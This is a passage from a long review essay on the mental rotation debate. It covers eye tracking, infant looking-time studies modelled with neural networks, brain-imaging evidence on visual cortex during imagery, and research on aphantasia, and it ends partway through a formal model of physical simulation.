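Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter looked for such steps in people's eye movements. They pointed out that a response time is a single number that means little without times from other conditions. An eye tracker, by contrast, can record many times a second what a person is looking at. In 1976 they reported three stages in the Shepard and Metzler task. People first searched for corresponding parts, then transformed and compared them, and finally checked whether the same rotation worked for the rest of the object. During the second stage, they looked back and forth between the arms of the two figures.

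These eye movements are hard to reconcile with the idea that people take in one object, turn it whole and compare it once. Funt objected that Just and Carpenter showed only objects rotated on the page, so people could have treated them as flat patterns. That would explain how people managed without finding an axis in depth, but not why they would need to keep looking back and forth between the figures if they were turning a complete image.

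The evidence on complexity is mixed. Cooper and Podgorny's finding that complicated polygons take no longer to turn than simple ones fits Funt's program. They used altered shapes to check that people remembered every corner, but Anderson noticed that the more complicated shapes had more corners altered. Suppose a third of the corners move in every shape, and a person checks any three. They will catch the change 80% of the time when there are 6 corners and still 72% of the time when there are 24. Good performance on the complicated shapes therefore doesn't show that people had turned every corner.

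Yuille and Steiger found that people speed up when they learn to ignore half of a cube figure, which also suggests that people don't always mentally rotate whole objects. They probably work part by part with unfamiliar solid objects and may rotate very familiar flat shapes whole.

Practice can also change the method people use. Tarr and Pinker's participants, for example, seem to have come to rely on stored views. So if reaction times no longer rise with angle after practice, that doesn't mean people have learned to rotate images faster.

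### Turning the figures by hand

The enactive account explains imagery without an inner display. On this view, seeing is actively exploring things, and imagining is going through part of that exploration when the thing isn't there. The psychologist Ulric Neisser held a view of this kind. In another commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, Janice Keenan and Richard Olson cited him for the point that someone imagining a walrus has to construct its tusk when they attend to it, rather than finding it in a finished picture. The philosopher John Heil similarly compared having an image to drawing a picture rather than looking at one.

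The account suggests that people doing mental rotation rehearse turning an object or watching it turn. This rehearsal should take longer for larger angles, because real turning does, and conflicting movements should interfere with it. Gardony, Taylor and Brunyé describe evidence for both predictions in *What Does Physical Rotation Reveal About Mental Rotation?* (2013). In one experiment from 1998, people did mental rotation while turning a joystick. They did better when the joystick turned in the same direction as the imagined object and worse when it turned the other way. In another experiment, people turned the figures with a dial, and their times rose with angle much as response times do in mental rotation.

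These results suggest that the systems people use to plan movements contribute to mental rotation. They don't rule out an inner display, because those systems might be what turns it. Kosslyn himself co-authored the joystick study.

Gardony and colleagues then had 32 students judge whether pairs of virtual cube figures matched, sometimes by imagining one figure turning and sometimes by turning it with a motion sensor inside a tennis ball. For matching pairs, response times rose with the starting angle in both tasks. Students were slower but more accurate when they turned the figure by hand.

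The students didn't line the figures up. When the objects were the same, the figures were still 49 degrees apart on average when the students answered. When a pair began only about 20 degrees apart, the students tended to turn the figures further apart. The researchers suggest that people look for a pair of views that shows the objects' features well. For mirror-image pairs, the final angle averaged 113 degrees, which is harder to interpret because no orientation makes such objects match.

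If people always stopped at 49 degrees, and their times depended only on how far they had turned the figure, a pair that started 20 degrees apart should take as long as one that started 78 degrees apart, because each needs a turn of 29 degrees. But the times rose steadily with the starting angle, so something besides the distance to a preferred view must have affected them. Individual trials may also have differed widely from the average.

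The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people turn an image until it matches, but doesn't refute it. The students might have turned the figure by hand until the remaining difference was easy to deal with, then done the rest in their heads.

People also use methods that don't involve turning anything. Hegarty (2017), in *Ability and sex differences in spatial thinking*, studied the test that Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse published in 1978, now the standard measure of mental rotation ability. Participants described their thinking during the test, reported their strategies afterwards, or both. Most combined imagined turning with analytic strategies, such as comparing features that stay the same in every orientation.

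Some of the most successful participants used an object's overall shape to rule out wrong answers, which left them with less to imagine. People who used this strategy more tended to score higher. These self-reports have the usual weaknesses of introspection, but the analytic strategies are sensible ways to solve the items, and a high score clearly doesn't require rotating an image every time. Some of these shortcuts don't work on Shepard and Metzler's mirror-image pairs, so the finding applies more strongly to the test than to their experiment.

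### Pigeons and infants

In 1982 Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius reported that pigeons could tell shapes from their mirror images at different orientations without taking longer at larger angles. People who judged the same shapes did take longer. The task therefore doesn't inherently require a process whose duration rises with the angle, and the rise in people's times reflects how they do it. The pigeons' times give no sign that they rotated anything.

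Infants can't pull a lever to answer "same" or "different", so researchers measure how long they look. In a common experiment, infants watch an object made of blocks turn back and forth through 240 degrees until they lose interest. They then see either the same object or its mirror image turning through the remaining 120 degrees. If infants look longer at one than at the other, researchers infer that they can tell the two apart, and often that they do so by mentally rotating the object. Researchers have reported such results in infants as young as three months.

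In *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (December 2025), Aubret and Triesch tested whether the task requires rotation. They trained a neural network on about 219,000 videos that move around everyday objects, to imitate what a child sees while crawling or walking around them. The network compared each new view with the views it had already seen and found the closest match, without rotating anything.

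This was enough to tell the original object from its mirror image when the old and new views differed by no more than about 20 degrees, as in most of the infant studies. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the images gave a similar pattern. These looking-time results therefore don't require mental rotation. However, the network had to use the closest match, and it failed when it averaged over all the views.

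With larger gaps, the network began to treat the mirror image as the more familiar object. Nine-month-olds in a 2018 study showed a similar reversal, looking longer at the mirror image when the gap was 1 degree and at the original when it was 54 degrees. The study attributed this to a switch from preferring new things to preferring familiar ones. The network's behavior suggests a simpler explanation, that the original looked newer from that angle.

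Aubret and Triesch also simulated an experiment in which an adult covers a toy on a turntable, turns it and uncovers it. Infants of 16 months looked longer when the toy faced the wrong way, but 14-month-olds did so only if they had handled the turntable beforehand. The network estimated the turn between the two views in three processing steps, which Aubret and Triesch consider too few for it to have rotated the object internally. It then compared this estimate with the actual turn. It nearly always picked the correct outcome with everyday objects, but it failed with cube figures and their mirror images when the turn was larger than about 10 degrees.

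The turntable results don't require mental rotation either, if infants can tell how far the turntable moved, as the simulation assumed. But the simulation doesn't show that infants use this simpler method, and its network saw far more objects than an infant does. The simulations also leave out experiments in which an object turns like a clock hand, including some where it passes behind a screen. Aubret and Triesch recommend testing children with cube figures and gaps of more than 20 degrees. Clearer evidence begins at around four or five, when children can describe what they are doing and some of their response times resemble those of adults.

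### What does the straight line depend on?

When the network was given single views of cube figures, as in the adult task, its ability to tell the original from its mirror image declined almost linearly as the angle grew, with a correlation of −0.96. If harder comparisons take longer, people who only compared views might take longer at wider angles without rotating an image. But the network was unreliable beyond about 50 degrees, whereas Shepard and Metzler's participants were right about 97% of the time overall, so some other process must have helped them at the wider angles.

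In *'Mental rotation', pictured rotation, and tandem rotation in depth*, Niall (1997) asked people to compare drawings of two flat shapes separated by a small, fixed angle in depth. When Niall tilted both shapes away from the viewer together, response times rose almost linearly with the tilt, about as steeply as when only one shape turned. The angle between the shapes can't explain this rise, because it stayed the same. Niall attributes the rise to foreshortening. A flat shape tilted by an angle *φ* takes up roughly cos *φ* of its original area on the page, so at 60 degrees its area is about half and it is harder to make out.

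People might have turned both shapes to face them before comparing them, and so still used mental rotation. But then the angle between the shapes wouldn't determine the reaction time, although most accounts of the task assume it does. Foreshortening can't explain all of the 1971 result, because Shepard and Metzler found that reaction times rose equally steeply with the angle when objects were rotated on the page, where nothing shrinks. Niall also didn't find the effect for shapes turned together on the page.

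The linear increase in reaction time with angle shows that some part of the processing takes longer roughly in proportion to the angle, or to something that changes along with it. This is evidence against theories in which people swap "top" for "right" in one step, or compare descriptions that leave out orientation. It doesn't show that people rotate the whole object, that they use a mental picture, or even that anything rotates.

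Cooper's interrupted rotations are hard to explain if people only compare parts or stored views. But Anderson's changing number and Funt's messages can explain them, because both pass through 60 degrees on the way to 120.

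## What does brain activity during imagery show?

Anderson had said that a pattern of activity on the brain's surface matching the imagined object would be evidence that was hard to explain away. By the early 1990s, researchers could look for such a pattern with brain scanners. They found that imagery activates many of the areas people use for seeing, and that mental rotation also activates areas people use for planning movements. They still disagree about whether any of this activity forms a picture.

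### A map of the visual field

The *primary visual cortex*, also called Area 17 or V1, lies at the back of the brain. Neighbouring points in a person's view activate neighbouring cells there, so the area works like a map. The centre of the view activates cells at the very back of the area, and points nearer the edge activate cells further forward. In a 1982 experiment that Pylyshyn describes, researchers injected monkeys with a radioactive sugar that active cells absorb, then had them stare at a pattern of flashing lights. The radioactivity in the monkeys' visual cortex formed a close copy of the pattern.

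Activity like this fits the definition of a depictive representation. In *Mental Images and the Brain*, Kosslyn (2005) argues that if people also use these mapped areas for imagery, then imagery doesn't rely only on language-like descriptions. In his theory, the mapped areas serve as the visual buffer. The brain stores shapes elsewhere in a compressed, non-depictive form and rebuilds them in the buffer through connections running back from the storage areas. Anatomists have found such connections in monkeys.

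### Small letters and large letters

In 1993 Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow. In the first two experiments, imagery seemed to activate the front of the primary visual cortex, which maps the edge of the view, even though the imagined patterns were small. *Visual Mental Imagery Activates Topographically Organized Visual Cortex* (1993) suggests that this activity may have come from a neighbouring area instead.

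The third experiment varied the size of the image. Sixteen people closed their eyes, heard the name of a letter and answered a question about its shape, such as whether the capital has only straight lines. They pictured each letter either as small as they could while still making it out, or as large as they could while still picturing the whole letter. Small letters produced more activity towards the back of the area, and large letters produced more about 20 millimetres further forward. Seeing real letters of different sizes should produce the same shift.

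Two other research groups then found no activity in the primary visual cortex during imagery. Kosslyn noticed that they had compared imagery with rest, and that one group had asked people to "visualize blackness" while resting. Resting may have activated the area too, in which case subtracting the resting scan from the imagery scan would have hidden the effect.

In 1995, Kosslyn's group compared blood flow in the brain during imagery with blood flow while people rested and while they listened to words. The participants then memorised line drawings and pictured them at the size of a square that took up 0.25, 4 or 16 degrees of their view. They answered questions about each drawing, such as whether its right side was higher than its left. Imagery increased blood flow in the primary visual cortex compared with listening, but not compared with rest. The location of the increase over listening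 depended on the size of the image.

This accounts for the failed replications, but it also means that the amount of activity is weak evidence that someone is having an image, since people resting in the dark also had plenty. The location of the activity is better evidence, because it shifted when the size of the image changed.

Resting scans don't explain every failure to find activity in the primary visual cortex, however. In 1996 Emmanuel Mellet and colleagues compared imagery with listening and still found none. Their participants imagined building a solid figure by adding blocks in one direction after another. Kosslyn and William Thompson later reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that early visual areas tend to be active when a task requires fine detail and the scanner is sensitive, but not when the task is about spatial relations. Mental rotation of cube figures is largely about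 spatial relations, so the areas that could most plausibly hold a picture may play little part in the experiments that started the debate.

### Does imagery depend on this activity?

Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, tested whether the visual cortex contributes to imagery or only becomes active during it. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts brain cells with magnetic pulses from outside the head. Participants pictured sets of stripes and compared them, for instance by length. They did worse after pulses aimed at the primary visual cortex than after a sham treatment. The pulses also impaired comparisons of visible stripes by a similar amount.

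This is stronger evidence than a scan because the experimenters changed the brain activity themselves. But the pulses may also have affected neighbouring areas. And even if people need the primary visual cortex for this task, they may not use it to display a picture. Pylyshyn points out that people could use the same system for seeing and imagining without forming pictures in either case.

Kosslyn's group also looked again at the 16 people who had pictured letters. Those with less blood flow in the primary visual cortex took longer to answer, with a correlation of −0.65. Because the sample is so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

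Martha Farah and colleagues reported in 1992 that after surgeons removed the visual cortex on one side of a woman's brain, the widest image she could form shrank by about half, while its height stayed the same. This fits the anatomy, since each side of the brain maps one half of the view. But Pylyshyn notes that nearly a year passed between the operation and the second test. By then she knew how narrow her view had become, and she may have used that knowledge when asked to imagine how something would look. Testing her before she got used to her new field of view would have been more informative.

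Other patients lose one ability and keep the other. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can't see but can still form images, which is a problem for a theory that locates images there. Kosslyn replies that imagery starts from stored memories, so it can survive damage to the processes that organise signals from the eyes. He also reports that only two thirds of the areas active in either seeing or imagining were active in both, so damage could affect just one. The overlap rose to about 90% when his group made the two tasks as similar as possible. Kosslyn's reply works well for patients who can see shapes but not recognise them, but less well for blindness caused by damage to the mapped cortex itself, unless the patients have kept part of the map. People probably don't need the primary visual cortex for every kind of image.

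### A different place or a larger picture?

Pylyshyn has a more basic objection to the experiments on size. Kosslyn's explanation of why people are slow to find details on small images requires larger images to cover more of the cortex. The scans showed only that large and small images activated different parts of it, and activity further forward in the brain wouldn't make details any easier to find.

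The method partly explains this. Subtracting one scan from another removes whatever the two have in common, and a large letter drawn in outline has most of its lines away from the centre. The activity for a large letter should then move outwards even if the cortex holds a picture. Still, Pylyshyn is right that nobody had shown an imagined object producing the equivalent of the monkeys' pattern of lights.

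He also argues that images don't behave like patterns on this map. If someone stares at a bright square and then looks at a wall, they see an afterimage whose apparent width is

*w* = 2*d* tan(*α*/2),

where *d* is the distance to the wall and *α* the visual angle of the square. The angle is fixed, so the afterimage looks twice as wide on a wall twice as far away. An imagined square doesn't grow in this way. The map is also flat, so it has the same trouble with rotation in depth as the grid in Kosslyn's program.

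Kosslyn gives the same answer about afterimages as about colour mixing, that imagery needn't involve such early stages of vision. He adds that the flat map belongs to a larger system in which the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, supply the third dimension. The second point is reasonable, but it means that areas outside the visual cortex would carry out much of the rotation of a cube figure.

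Pylyshyn adds that finding a picture in the brain wouldn't explain how people use it. Seeing forms a picture on the retina, but that picture doesn't explain how people recognise what is in it.

### Reading imagined people and places from brain scans

Newer studies look at the pattern of brain activity instead of its overall location. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Researchers train a computer program, called a decoder, on scans of people looking at different things, then test whether it can tell which of those things people are imagining. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) calls this *cross-decoding*. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* lists several studies in which it worked.

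A decoder trained only on seeing can identify what someone is imagining only if imagining an object produces a brain pattern like the one produced by seeing it. Its success is therefore better evidence of overlap between imagining and seeing than the earlier scans. A decoder trained on imagery could succeed by detecting any difference in brain activity between imagined objects, and some difference must exist whenever people imagine different things.

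According to *Shaping the Space* (2025), the activity patterns for seeing and imagining are detectably similar in the primary visual cortex, but they become more alike at higher levels of the visual system. Kosslyn's theory most needs the overlap in the primary visual cortex, because on his own account the higher areas that store shapes don't depict them.

*Visual imagery of familiar people and places in category selective cortex* (2025) reports a similar contrast. The researchers tried to identify from brain scans which familiar person or place someone was imagining. Using activity in the primary visual cortex, they could distinguish places but not people. Using activity in higher areas that specialise in faces or places, they could mostly identify which one it was. They suggest that the imagined places differed more in appearance than the people did. The scans may also not have been sensitive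 enough to pick up the differences between people.

For spatial properties, the parietal lobes seem to matter more. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which parietal activity represented the orientation of an imagined pattern more strongly than activity in the primary visual cortex did. It also cites Hawes and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 46 experiments, in which imagining spatial relations activated a pathway towards the parietal lobes, while imagining objects mainly activated a lower pathway on the left side of the brain.

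Some researchers now try to reconstruct the imagined picture itself, and *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reviews their methods. A realistic reconstruction could mislead, because a program that detected only that someone was thinking of a beach could draw a convincing beach. *AVID* (2026), which presents scans of people forming visual images in response to sounds, notes that there is no original picture to compare the reconstruction with. It also cautions against treating imagery as a replay of perception, since activity during imagery may be weaker, less stable in its location and more dependent on meaning.

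### A direction that turns in a monkey's brain

None of these studies followed an imagined rotation from one moment to the next. Georgopoulos and colleagues came closer in *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989) by recording from individual cells. They trained a rhesus monkey to move its arm in the direction 90° anticlockwise from a light. If the light appeared at 12 o'clock, for example, the monkey had to move towards 9 o'clock. The light's position changed from trial to trial, so the monkey couldn't simply learn one movement.

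Many cells in the motor cortex, which controls movement, respond most strongly to movement in a particular direction. Researchers can combine their activity into a single arrow called the *population vector*:

**P** = Σ *w*ᵢ**c**ᵢ,

where **c**ᵢ is an arrow pointing in the direction that cell *i* prefers and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to it by the cell's activity. Georgopoulos and colleagues calculated this arrow repeatedly between the appearance of the light and the start of the movement. At first it pointed towards the light. It then turned gradually anticlockwise until it pointed in the direction of the movement, at an average of 732 degrees a second. A quarter-turn at that speed takes about 123 milliseconds.

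This looks like a direct observation of an analog process, but a turning arrow doesn't require anything to turn. Suppose the motor cortex contains one signal for the direction of the light, with strength *s*, and another for the direction of the movement, with strength *m*. Neither signal changes direction. The combined arrow points at an angle *φ* from the light, where

tan *φ* = *m*/*s*.

As the first signal fades and the second grows, *φ* rises smoothly from 0 to 90 degrees. It passes through 45 degrees when the signals are equally strong, even though neither represents a movement in that direction. Computer simulations of this kind can also activate cells that prefer the directions in between, which researchers had thought only a real rotation would do. Having the monkey move directly away from the light could separate the two explanations. Two opposite signals would cancel out before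 the combined direction reversed, whereas a rotating direction would point sideways partway through.

Even if the direction does turn, it is the direction of a planned arm movement, which a single angle can describe. The result would then be evidence for intermediate states but not for pictures, much like Anderson's example of a number that changes in small steps.

### Which areas are active when people rotate objects?

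In *Neuroimaging studies of mental rotation*, Zacks (2008) combined the results of 32 articles, which reported 320 locations of activity. Zacks argued that brain scans would support an analog process working on spatial representations if activity appeared in areas known to contain maps of space and increased with the amount of rotation. To check whether it increased with rotation, Zacks separated 213 locations that came from well-controlled comparisons, such as large rotations against small ones in the same task, from 107 that came from looser comparisons, such as rotation against staring at a cross.

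Activity was most consistent around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in each parietal lobe, and it appeared there in the well-controlled comparisons too. In monkeys, cells in this region represent the locations of things the animal is about to look at or reach for. Zacks concluded that both conditions were met and that there was relatively good support for continuous rotation of spatial representations.

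The analysis found only one cluster in the primary visual cortex. It measured 0.06 cubic centimetres, compared with about 51 around the two intraparietal sulci, and it did not appear in the well-controlled comparisons.

The evidence for continuous rotation is weaker than the evidence for parietal involvement. Activity, like response times, could increase with the angle just because the comparison gets harder. Zacks acknowledges that people might rotate parts instead of whole objects, and that these areas also respond during unrelated tasks. A map of locations also doesn't have to show what an object looks like. Kosslyn describes the parietal map as marking parts and objects with separate points, which is closer to Hinton's list of positions than to a grid that depicts a letter.

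Mental rotation also activated brain areas used to plan and carry out movements. Some of this activity probably came from pressing buttons to answer, but Zacks found that activity near the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, remained in comparisons that controlled for the button presses.

How people imagine the rotation seems to affect activity in motor areas. In 2001 Kosslyn and colleagues told people to imagine either twisting an object by hand or watching an electric motor turn it. Response times suggested that people mentally rotated the object in both cases, but only imagined twisting activated the motor area. In 2003 Maryjane Wraga and colleagues found that people who had first practised on pictures of hands showed more activity in motor areas when they rotated abstract objects, perhaps because they kept using the same method. A later analysis, *Effects of Stimulus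 Type and Strategy on Mental Rotation Network*, found activity in areas for movement and touch on both sides of the brain when people rotated body parts rather than other objects.

### Turning a joystick out of sight

The joystick experiment mentioned earlier tested a specific version of the idea that people rehearse turning an object. Wexler, Kosslyn and Berthoz (1998), in *Motor Processes in Mental Rotation*, proposed that a person plans to turn the object but, instead of moving, predicts what they would see if they turned it. The brain makes similar predictions for eye movements. Before a monkey moves its eyes, for instance, some cells in its brain adjust to where things will appear after the movement.

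The 12 participants couldn't see the joystick, which they had practised turning at either 45 or 90 degrees a second. In each trial, they studied a flat shape for five seconds. An arrow then appeared for 1.5 seconds to show how far the shape would be tilted, and they began turning both the imagined shape and the joystick. When the tilted shape appeared, they pressed a foot switch to say whether it was the original or its mirror image.

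In the first session, people took 1.68 seconds on average when the joystick and the image turned the same way, and 2.13 seconds when the two turned in opposite directions. Among people who turned the joystick slowly, a shape tilted 45 degrees in the joystick's direction was easier to judge than an upright one, as if moving the joystick had also turned the image.

A simpler explanation is that people find it hard to keep two opposite directions in mind. Wexler and colleagues therefore also looked at speed. Half the participants switched from the slow joystick speed to the fast one in the second session, and their mental rotation became much faster. The other half switched from fast to slow, and their mental rotation became slightly slower despite the extra practice. A conflict between directions wouldn't produce this result. However, the researchers calculated mental speed by dividing the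 angle by the whole response time, so people who moved their hands quickly may just have done everything more quickly.

The effect of direction almost disappeared in the second session, when the averages were 1.60 and 1.65 seconds. Some participants said they had by then stopped rotating the shapes and were relying on landmarks or memory. Turning the joystick had also become more automatic, so it presumably required less planning. Wohlschläger later found that planning a hand movement interferes with mental rotation, while preparing it or carrying it out does not, which fits the second explanation.

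However, *Motor Processes in Children's Mental Rotation* (2009) reports this interference in children aged five and eight but not in eleven-year-olds or adults. Zacks suggests that people draw on their experience of handling objects when it helps with the task. If they imagine gripping a cube figure, they can predict its new view using the brain's well-practised methods for tracking a moving hand, because the figure turns with the hand. They don't have this help when they imagine a motor turning the figure.

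## Can people without visual imagery still simulate?

Some people say they can't picture anything. They know what a lemon looks like and can describe one, but they see nothing when they try to picture it. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named this *aphantasia*. Some people have it all their lives, and others develop it after an injury or illness.

In most people, it is hard to tell whether a visual image produces the answer to a mental rotation task or just accompanies the process that does. If the image produces the answer, aphantasic people should fail at these tasks or need another way to do them.

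### How can researchers tell that someone has no images?

Researchers identify aphantasia, the lack of visual imagery, mostly by asking people what they can picture. In the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), people try to picture things such as a rising sun. They rate 16 images from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as real seeing), so total scores run from 16 to 80. In *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, Jin, Hsu and Li (2024) show that the cut-off greatly affects how many people count as having aphantasia. In one study, 3.9% of people scored between 16 and 32, but only 0.8% scored 16. In another, 8.9% of adults said they had aphantasia, though only 1.5% scored low enough on the questionnaire to qualify.

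Several other measures are consistent with these reports. In *binocular rivalry*, each eye sees a different picture, and people are usually aware of only one at a time. Imagining one beforehand makes most people more likely to see it, but has almost no effect on aphantasic people. Their pupils narrow in real light but not when they try to imagine something bright. Their skin shows no sign of arousal when they read frightening stories.

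Aphantasic people are therefore unlikely to have ordinary images that they merely describe differently. But these tests involve colour, brightness and emotional force, and don't test whether someone can represent how an object's parts would be arranged after it is rotated.

### A man who lost his images

Much of the recent interest in aphantasia began with M.X., a man who suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife, his friends or familiar places after a procedure on his coronary arteries. In 2010 Zeman and colleagues gave him a version of Shepard and Metzler's task. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes the results. Ten comparison participants took longer as the angle between the two objects grew, except at 180 degrees. M.X. took longer at 40 degrees than at zero, but his times then stayed flat up to 160 degrees. He was slower overall but as accurate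 as the comparison participants, and he said he had compared the objects' angles by eye.

We would expect these times from someone who wasn't rotating anything. Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia*, therefore gave M.X., by then 71, a task that was harder to do without rotating. He saw one letter at a time, for half a second, and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image, with no second object to compare it with.

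M.X. was right on 96% of normal letters and 94% of mirror-image ones, which made him almost exactly as accurate as eleven men of similar age and intelligence. This time, his responses slowed as the tilt increased. On normal letters, tilting added an average of 136 milliseconds to his times and 138 to theirs. The tilts averaged 90 degrees, so if the extra time was proportional to the tilt, M.X. and the other men all took about 1.5 milliseconds per degree on average. On mirror-image letters, tilting added only 94 milliseconds for M.X. and 197 for the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

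Zhao and colleagues also recorded a voltage over the parietal lobes that normally becomes more negative the further people have to rotate a letter. M.X. showed this pattern for normal letters but not for mirror-image ones. They concluded that he could rotate a familiar letter in some form other than a picture, and that he didn't consistently rotate mirror-image ones.

But M.X.'s response times also rose with tilt for the mirror-image letters. Either a rise in response times doesn't require the process that this voltage reflects, or the recordings missed it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal could disappear from the average if he began rotating the letters at different moments on different trials, or if he varied his method.

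They also repeated the test with cube figures and again found no reliable rise in M.X.'s times. But he got only 61% right and a new comparison group got only 66%, when guessing would give 50%. Many of the answers must have been guesses, so the times are poor evidence of how anyone did the task.

### Do aphantasic people's times rise with the angle?

People without visual imagery do still simulate, at least on average. Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022) compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia to 20 with ordinary imagery, matched for age and estimated IQ, in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery*. The aphantasia group's average VVIQ score was about 17, and the other group's was about 64. Everyone judged 96 pairs of cube figures, and the researchers told them not to use their hands or heads to help.

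The aphantasic group was about as accurate as the other group, and both groups took longer at larger angles. Pounder and colleagues found no sign that the angle affected the groups differently. They adjusted the response times statistically before comparing them, so this result isn't quite the same as finding equal rotation speeds in degrees per second.

The 17 aphantasic participants who scored 16 on the questionnaire were slower than the comparison group, with no clear sign that the gap grew with the angle. Pounder and colleagues advise caution about this result because they found it only after running many extra tests.

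The rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers kept angles at which the task got harder in the expected order. They planned to use six angles but dropped three after a pilot study in which people did better at those angles than at supposedly easier ones, leaving 40, 85 and 220 degrees. In about half of the "different" pairs, the objects weren't mirror images, so participants could reject some of those pairs by noticing a difference in shape. Neither problem affects the comparison between the groups.

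In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) tested a large group of aphantasic people on cube figures and on drawings of a human figure with a shape in each hand. In the second task, people said which hand held the shape that matched the background. The aphantasic group was slower but more accurate than the comparison group on both tasks. In both groups, response times and errors increased linearly with the angle of rotation.

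The overall difference between the groups could plausibly be explained by aphantasic people being more careful, because people usually make fewer mistakes when they take longer. Within the comparison group, people who answered the cube task faster made more errors. But among the aphantasic participants, faster people were more accurate, so differences in caution can't explain the pattern within that group.

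The comparison group mostly said they imagined the object turning, while the aphantasic group reported favouring analytic strategies. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024) gives an example from the task with the human figure. The figure's right hand is on your right if its back is to you, and on your left if it faces you. Someone who knows this rule doesn't need to imagine the figure turning.

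A rule like this should take about the same time at most angles, with an occasional extra step, so it doesn't explain why response times rose in a straight line. People who compare cube figures part by part might take longer at wider angles because the matching parts look less alike. Another possibility is that people rotated the object on some trials and used a rule on others. If they rotated on a proportion *p* of trials, and both methods had the same starting time *a*, their average would be

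*T* = *a* + *pbθ*,

where *b* is the time they need for each degree of the angle *θ* when they do rotate.

Someone who mentally rotated the object on half the trials would still produce a straight line when response time is plotted against angle, but with half the slope. We can't conclude from the average line that aphantasic people rotated the object every time, or from their preference for analytic strategies that they never did.

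Results from a brain-scanning experiment differ again. In *Neural correlates of mental rotation in aphantasia*, Paul, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had people with and without aphantasia judge cube figures at four angles, and found no difference in their response times. Accuracy was similar up to 100 degrees, but the aphantasic group did worse at 150. That group also had more activity in frontal and parietal areas, which the researchers interpret as extra effort to make up for missing images. But parietal areas are also active in ordinary mental rotation, so the extra activity could equally mean that aphantasic people relied more on spatial processing.

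People with aphantasia can do mental rotation well without reporting images, and their response times usually rise with the angle of rotation. These findings are more consistent than the results on whether aphantasia makes people better at mental rotation, which conflict, so it is too early to say that it does.

### Spatial imagery without visual detail

In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that most aphantasic people lack visual-object imagery but still have spatial imagery. Visual-object imagery includes colour, brightness and texture, while spatial imagery represents locations, directions and shapes more schematically. A person can learn an object's shape by sight or touch, so a representation of shape needn't be visual.

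The distinction between spatial imagery and imagery of colour and brightness explains both sets of results. In people who can't imagine colour or brightness, imagery should not affect binocular rivalry or the pupils, but these people could still represent how a cube figure would be arranged after a turn. The VVIQ would miss this ability because it asks people to compare their images with normal vision. Phillips notes that aphantasic people score as well as others on the spatial imagery questions of another questionnaire, which asks about spatial imagery separately.

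Further support comes from studies, cited by Pounder and colleagues, in which people blind from birth did mental rotation tasks as accurately as sighted people, though more slowly. These tasks therefore can't require a visual image.

The evidence on aphantasic people's spatial imagery is more mixed than Phillips suggests. Jin and colleagues report that aphantasic people do as well as other people in some studies, better in others and worse in a few. In one large study, 54% of people who lacked visual imagery said they also lacked every other kind of imagery. Some of them might still represent space without experiencing anything, but then it is unclear why this should be called "imagery".

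### Images that people don't notice

Aphantasic people might also form visual images without being conscious of them. In 2025 Matthias Michel and colleagues compared aphantasia to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

Some behaviour fits this idea. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo in which people answered comparison questions from memory, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Aphantasic people were as accurate as others but slower on everything except questions about spatial layout. They may have used images they weren't aware of, but they could also have relied on stored facts. Their normal speed on the spatial questions fits Phillips's account particularly well.

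Phillips objects that unconscious images should still have effects. An unconscious image of a bright shape, for example, should make the pupils narrow, but aphantasic people's pupils don't. One reply is that aphantasic people don't try to form images because they believe they can't. But in the pupil experiment, their pupils responded to how many things they had to imagine, which suggests they were trying. In the experiment with frightening stories, researchers excluded trials in which people hadn't properly read and understood the text.

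This is a good objection to the idea that aphantasic people have ordinary images and lack only awareness of them. It works less well against the idea that their images are weaker or more schematic. Researchers have also decoded information from aphantasic people's early visual cortex, although such activity needn't be a picture. In *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025) developed a test that doesn't rely on people's reports of their images. It uses priming, in which one thing affects how people respond to the next.

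Zhao and colleagues offer a different argument against unconscious images. If M.X. lacked only awareness of his images, they reason, the rotation signal should have appeared for both kinds of letter. But they had acknowledged that timing might make the signal disappear, so its absence for mirror-image letters isn't enough to rule out unconscious images.

Some evidence for hidden simulation relies on a different sense of "simulation". In an experiment by Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), people decided whether one thing, such as a mane, was part of another, such as a lion. Aphantasic people showed signs of using perceptual information much as other people did, and the researchers called this mental simulation. But remembering that a lion has a mane doesn't involve running a model through successive states, so the result has little bearing on rotation.

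### Physics without graphics

Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, explain aphantasia by comparing the mind to the software behind video games. Such software usually has one component that computes where objects are and how they move, and another that draws them. They propose that people have a similar division between physical simulation and graphical rendering, and that in aphantasia the simulation works but the rendering doesn't.

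*Chain of Time* (2025) gives a formal version of the idea. Let *I* be a picture of a scene and *X* a description of its physical state, such as what objects are present and where. Leaving out the noise that affects each step, a prediction goes as follows:

*Xₜ* = *φ*(*Iₜ*)

*Xₜ₊₁* = *τ*(*Xₜ*)

*Iₜ₊₁* = *φ*⁻¹(*Xₜ₊₁*).

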